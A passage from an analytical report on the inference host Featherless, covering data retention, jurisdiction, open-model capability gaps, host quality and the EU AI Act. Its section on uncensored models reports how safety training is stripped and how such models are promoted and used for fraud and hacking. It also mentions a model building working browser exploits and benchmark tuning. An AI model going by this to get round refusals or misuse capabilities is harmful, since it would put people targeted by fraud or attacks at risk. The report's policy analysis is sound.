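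The promise covers only API requests, and an agent's permanent storage is meant to keep files. Featherless's discount on repeated input also suggests that it keeps the KV cache for a while after the answer. The cache is derived from the customer's text, though it isn't a log and may last only minutes. A company with strict rules should ask how long Featherless keeps the cache and whether it leaves the GPU server's memory.

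Customers with dedicated GPUs can choose the region they run in. In December 2026 Featherless offered dedicated GPUs in the United States, the EU and Southeast Asia, and promised that the customer's data would stay in the chosen region. But it also describes its shared public service as the "burst and failover ceiling" for business customers, meaning that the shared service takes the overflow when their own GPUs are full or down. Featherless doesn't say whether the overflow also stays in the region, so a European customer would need that guarantee in the contract.

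Some of the wording in the privacy policy, last updated in June 2024, is also out of date or careless. It says "We do not transfer your personal data internationally." At least for account details, this is hard to reconcile with a San Francisco company that has staff on several continents and customers in Europe.

### Why the server's location doesn't settle the law

A server in Frankfurt is subject to German and EU law, but the company that controls it may also have to obey another country's courts. Featherless describes itself in its terms as a Delaware company and applies New York law to its contracts. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers of communications and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored. US law defines remote computing as offering the public computer storage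 or processing, which probably includes an inference API.

European law also applies across borders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company that offers services to people in the EU even if all its servers are in Texas. Under Article 48, a foreign court order isn't enough by itself to justify handing over personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. The GDPR allows transfers on some other grounds, but a US company with European customers could still receive an order it can't obey without breaking European law.

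Competitors use this as a selling point. Infercom, a Luxembourg host, argues on its sales page, *EU Sovereign AI Inference Platform*, that many providers comply with the GDPR but few are "truly sovereign", because American authorities can demand data from US companies wherever they store it. The CLOUD Act supports the basic point, but Infercom doesn't mention that the authorities need a valid legal order.

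For a customer worried about such orders, the no-logging promise matters more than where the servers are, since Featherless can't hand over prompts it no longer has. It could still have to hand over account records and agents' files. US courts can also order the interception of future messages, which doesn't require old logs.

Under the GDPR, a European business that sends personal data to a supplier for processing also needs a contract that sets out what the supplier may do with it. Featherless provides this contract on request, so a business that signs up online and starts sending customer records without asking for one could break the rules.

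None of this is unique to open models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe*, eligible API customers can have their requests processed in Europe with nothing stored afterwards. OpenAI is also a US company, so the legal position is similar. But a customer with open weights can move them to a European host or its own building, where no American company controls the data. Open weights also let a customer use a Chinese model without sending anything to China, because the model runs on the host's computers and its developer doesn't receive the prompts.

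### How far behind are the best open models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

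The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

These figures may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in the training data. The private results therefore probably better predict how a model will handle a company's own work, though the post predates K3.1 Pro.

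A few months' delay matters little for many uses. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored K3.1 Pro at 55 and Opus at 58. Cheah told Latka that open models are "more than sufficient" for a lot of customers once they move to production. The delay matters more for difficult programming or research, where a better model may finish a task that the older one can't.

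None of this applies to the typical model in Featherless's catalogue, which is a fine-tune of a small model that is often a few years old. It can be a good choice for a particular language or style of writing, but it is far less capable than frontier models.

### The dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. In October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) presented a timeline of important open-weight releases in which all four entries for 2026 came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. Every model that Featherless listed at more than 400 billion parameters in August also came from a Chinese developer. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so customers who want a large American model now have another option, but choosing it adds about three months' delay.

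If the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, customers would keep the models they have but fall further behind each month. Moonshot has a commercial reason to keep publishing, since other companies can then serve its models on their own chips when it lacks the capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Its reason to publish would weaken if it had enough chips to serve everyone, and a change in Chinese or American policy could end the supply of new weights regardless.

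### The same model on different hosts

Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name and give answers of different quality. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that the choice of host affected scores more than any other part of model access. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others allowed less output than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how much GPT-OSS 120B should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These problems affected newer models more than established ones.

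Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so its results mix reliability with quality. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but a host can fix a rate limit more easily than a badly converted model.

*DiFR* (2025) measured the answers more directly. The researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with the randomness turned off, and compared about 500,000 tokens from each host with what their own copy would have chosen. The hosts differed substantially. A difference shows that a host runs the model differently, for example with another number format, but it doesn't prove that the host's answers are worse.

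Developers have noticed the problem too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company tested various third-party hosts after seeing odd benchmark results and found "widespread" differences from its own API. Many of the cases it investigated came from wrong sampler settings, which are easy to correct. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in the finding, but it published the tests so that anyone can repeat them.

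Featherless serves most models in FP8, and results differ on how much this lowers accuracy. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of GPT-OSS 120B. The six that used FP8 or carried a label such as "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a harder contest. But *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found an average loss of only 0.8 percent with FP8 on tasks with long texts, and clearly larger losses with four-bit formats.

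The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of FP8 itself, because the study behind it compared number formats directly, while Gao and colleagues compared whole services that may differ in other ways. Their result is also hard to interpret because most of GPT-OSS 120B's weights are four-bit to begin with, so storing them in eight bits shouldn't lose much. The AIME has only 30 questions, so 9 points is less than three questions. Gao and colleagues also give two different figures, 9.5 and 12.5 points, for the largest gap between hosts on that test.

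Featherless at least tells customers what precision it uses. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper from the operators of the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, reports that some hosts may use lower precision without saying so.

A customer can check for large differences cheaply. Repeating the DiFR test on a 9B model would use about 500,000 output tokens, which cost 8 cents at Featherless's August price. The customer would also pay for the input tokens and a GPU to run the reference copy. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the reference copy would be the main expense, so it is easier to run Moonshot's published tests and compare the scores with the official ones.

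### Models with weakened safety training

Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, such as help with serious crimes. Anyone with the weights can weaken or remove this training, and many people publish the modified models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. After November 2025, new ones appeared nearly four times as fast as before.

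Featherless admits models automatically by download count, and its published conditions include no safety test, so popular uncensored models enter the catalogue like any others. Featherless' *Best uncensored AI models 2026* (2026) counted 781 of them in July, or 2 to 3 percent of the catalogue. The company also promotes them in its website footer, which lists "Uncensored Models" among the top uses, next to coding and reasoning, and in its guide, which presents the lack of logging as a reason to use them on Featherless.

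Featherless mentions adult fiction and security research as uses for these models, because an ordinary model may refuse legitimate requests in those areas. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. The 25 percent figure is only a rough guide to intent, because an AI model did much of the sorting and the count doesn't show how often people use the applications.

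### What Featherless forbids and what it can see

Featherless's terms forbid customers from breaking the law, violating other people's rights, attacking the service, or passing off a model's output as human writing. The terms don't list specific banned uses, such as weapons or fraud. Customers must follow each model's licence and compensate Featherless if they don't.

Many licences contain such a list. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers examined in 2023 all published rules on how people could use their models, but gave little information about how they applied them. Developers of open models find their rules especially hard to enforce because they can't see what happens on other people's computers. A host could see this, but Featherless leaves compliance to the customer.

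Featherless's terms and privacy policy don't describe any screening of prompts or answers. The company might still screen them, since a program can check a request while the model is processing it without storing anything. Other companies combine screening with deletion. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells closed models, Anthropic may run classifiers on prompts and outputs to detect risks, and deletes them after generation, with exceptions for legal duties and malicious use.

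Without logs, a host has much more trouble detecting misuse spread over many requests. One question about a piece of code usually looks harmless, and its purpose may become clear only from the questions around it. The host also can't look back after a complaint to see what a customer did. Featherless still has account details and token counts, which can show an unusual amount of traffic but not what it was for. Keeping only the requests that a classifier flags would solve part of this, but Featherless would have to give up its simple promise that nothing is ever stored.

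Screening by hosts would achieve little for small models. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of the models it counted had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and that 43 percent of the applications referred to a popular program for running models locally. Screening would matter more for large models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Featherless sells access to GLM 5.3 by the token. Someone determined to avoid screening could still rent GPUs by the hour, but that takes more money and skill than using an API key.

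### The case for open access

Cheah argues for hosting everything on the grounds that a handful of companies shouldn't decide who may use AI and for what. Cheah gave Latka the example of a grandmother in Malaysia who speaks Thai, Cantonese, Hokkien and some Malay, but neither English nor Chinese. A large AI company may see too little profit in serving her well. A group in Southeast Asia can train an open model such as SEA-LION for the region's languages, and a host with a large catalogue makes it available to people who don't own a GPU. Cheah also mentioned models that advise farmers in particular regions.

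This argument is strong for the Thai model but weaker for models without safety training, because a host could carry the Thai model and leave those out. Removing all 781 would leave at least 97 percent of the catalogue. Supporters of open access can answer that labels are a poor test of danger. Filtering by label would remove a novelist's writing assistant along with a tool for fraud, and it would miss any harmful model whose maker gave it an innocent name. It would also give the host the power over other people's choices that Cheah objects to. Testing how models behave would be more accurate, but Featherless would have to test tens of thousands of them on a budget of $20 million.

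### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for general-purpose models on the developers that release them in Europe. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

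Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider too, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Even the conversion that produced QRWKV-72B used less than 0.005 percent of the original's training tokens. Almost no fine-tune will reach the threshold, so most people who remove a model's safety training have no duties under these rules, although other laws still apply to them.

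The Act has no separate category for a company that only runs other people's models. Featherless offers GLM under the name of the model's developer, so Featherless probably isn't its provider. Featherless has clearer duties for a finished product such as its chat application, because the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A customer who builds a product on the API can have the same duty, and heavier ones if the product does something the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants.

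European customers also face a regulatory risk that they can't remove by changing hosts. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the rules. If it did this to a leading Chinese model, hosts might have to stop offering it in the EU, and a customer with its own copy of the weights would need legal advice before continuing to use it in a product.
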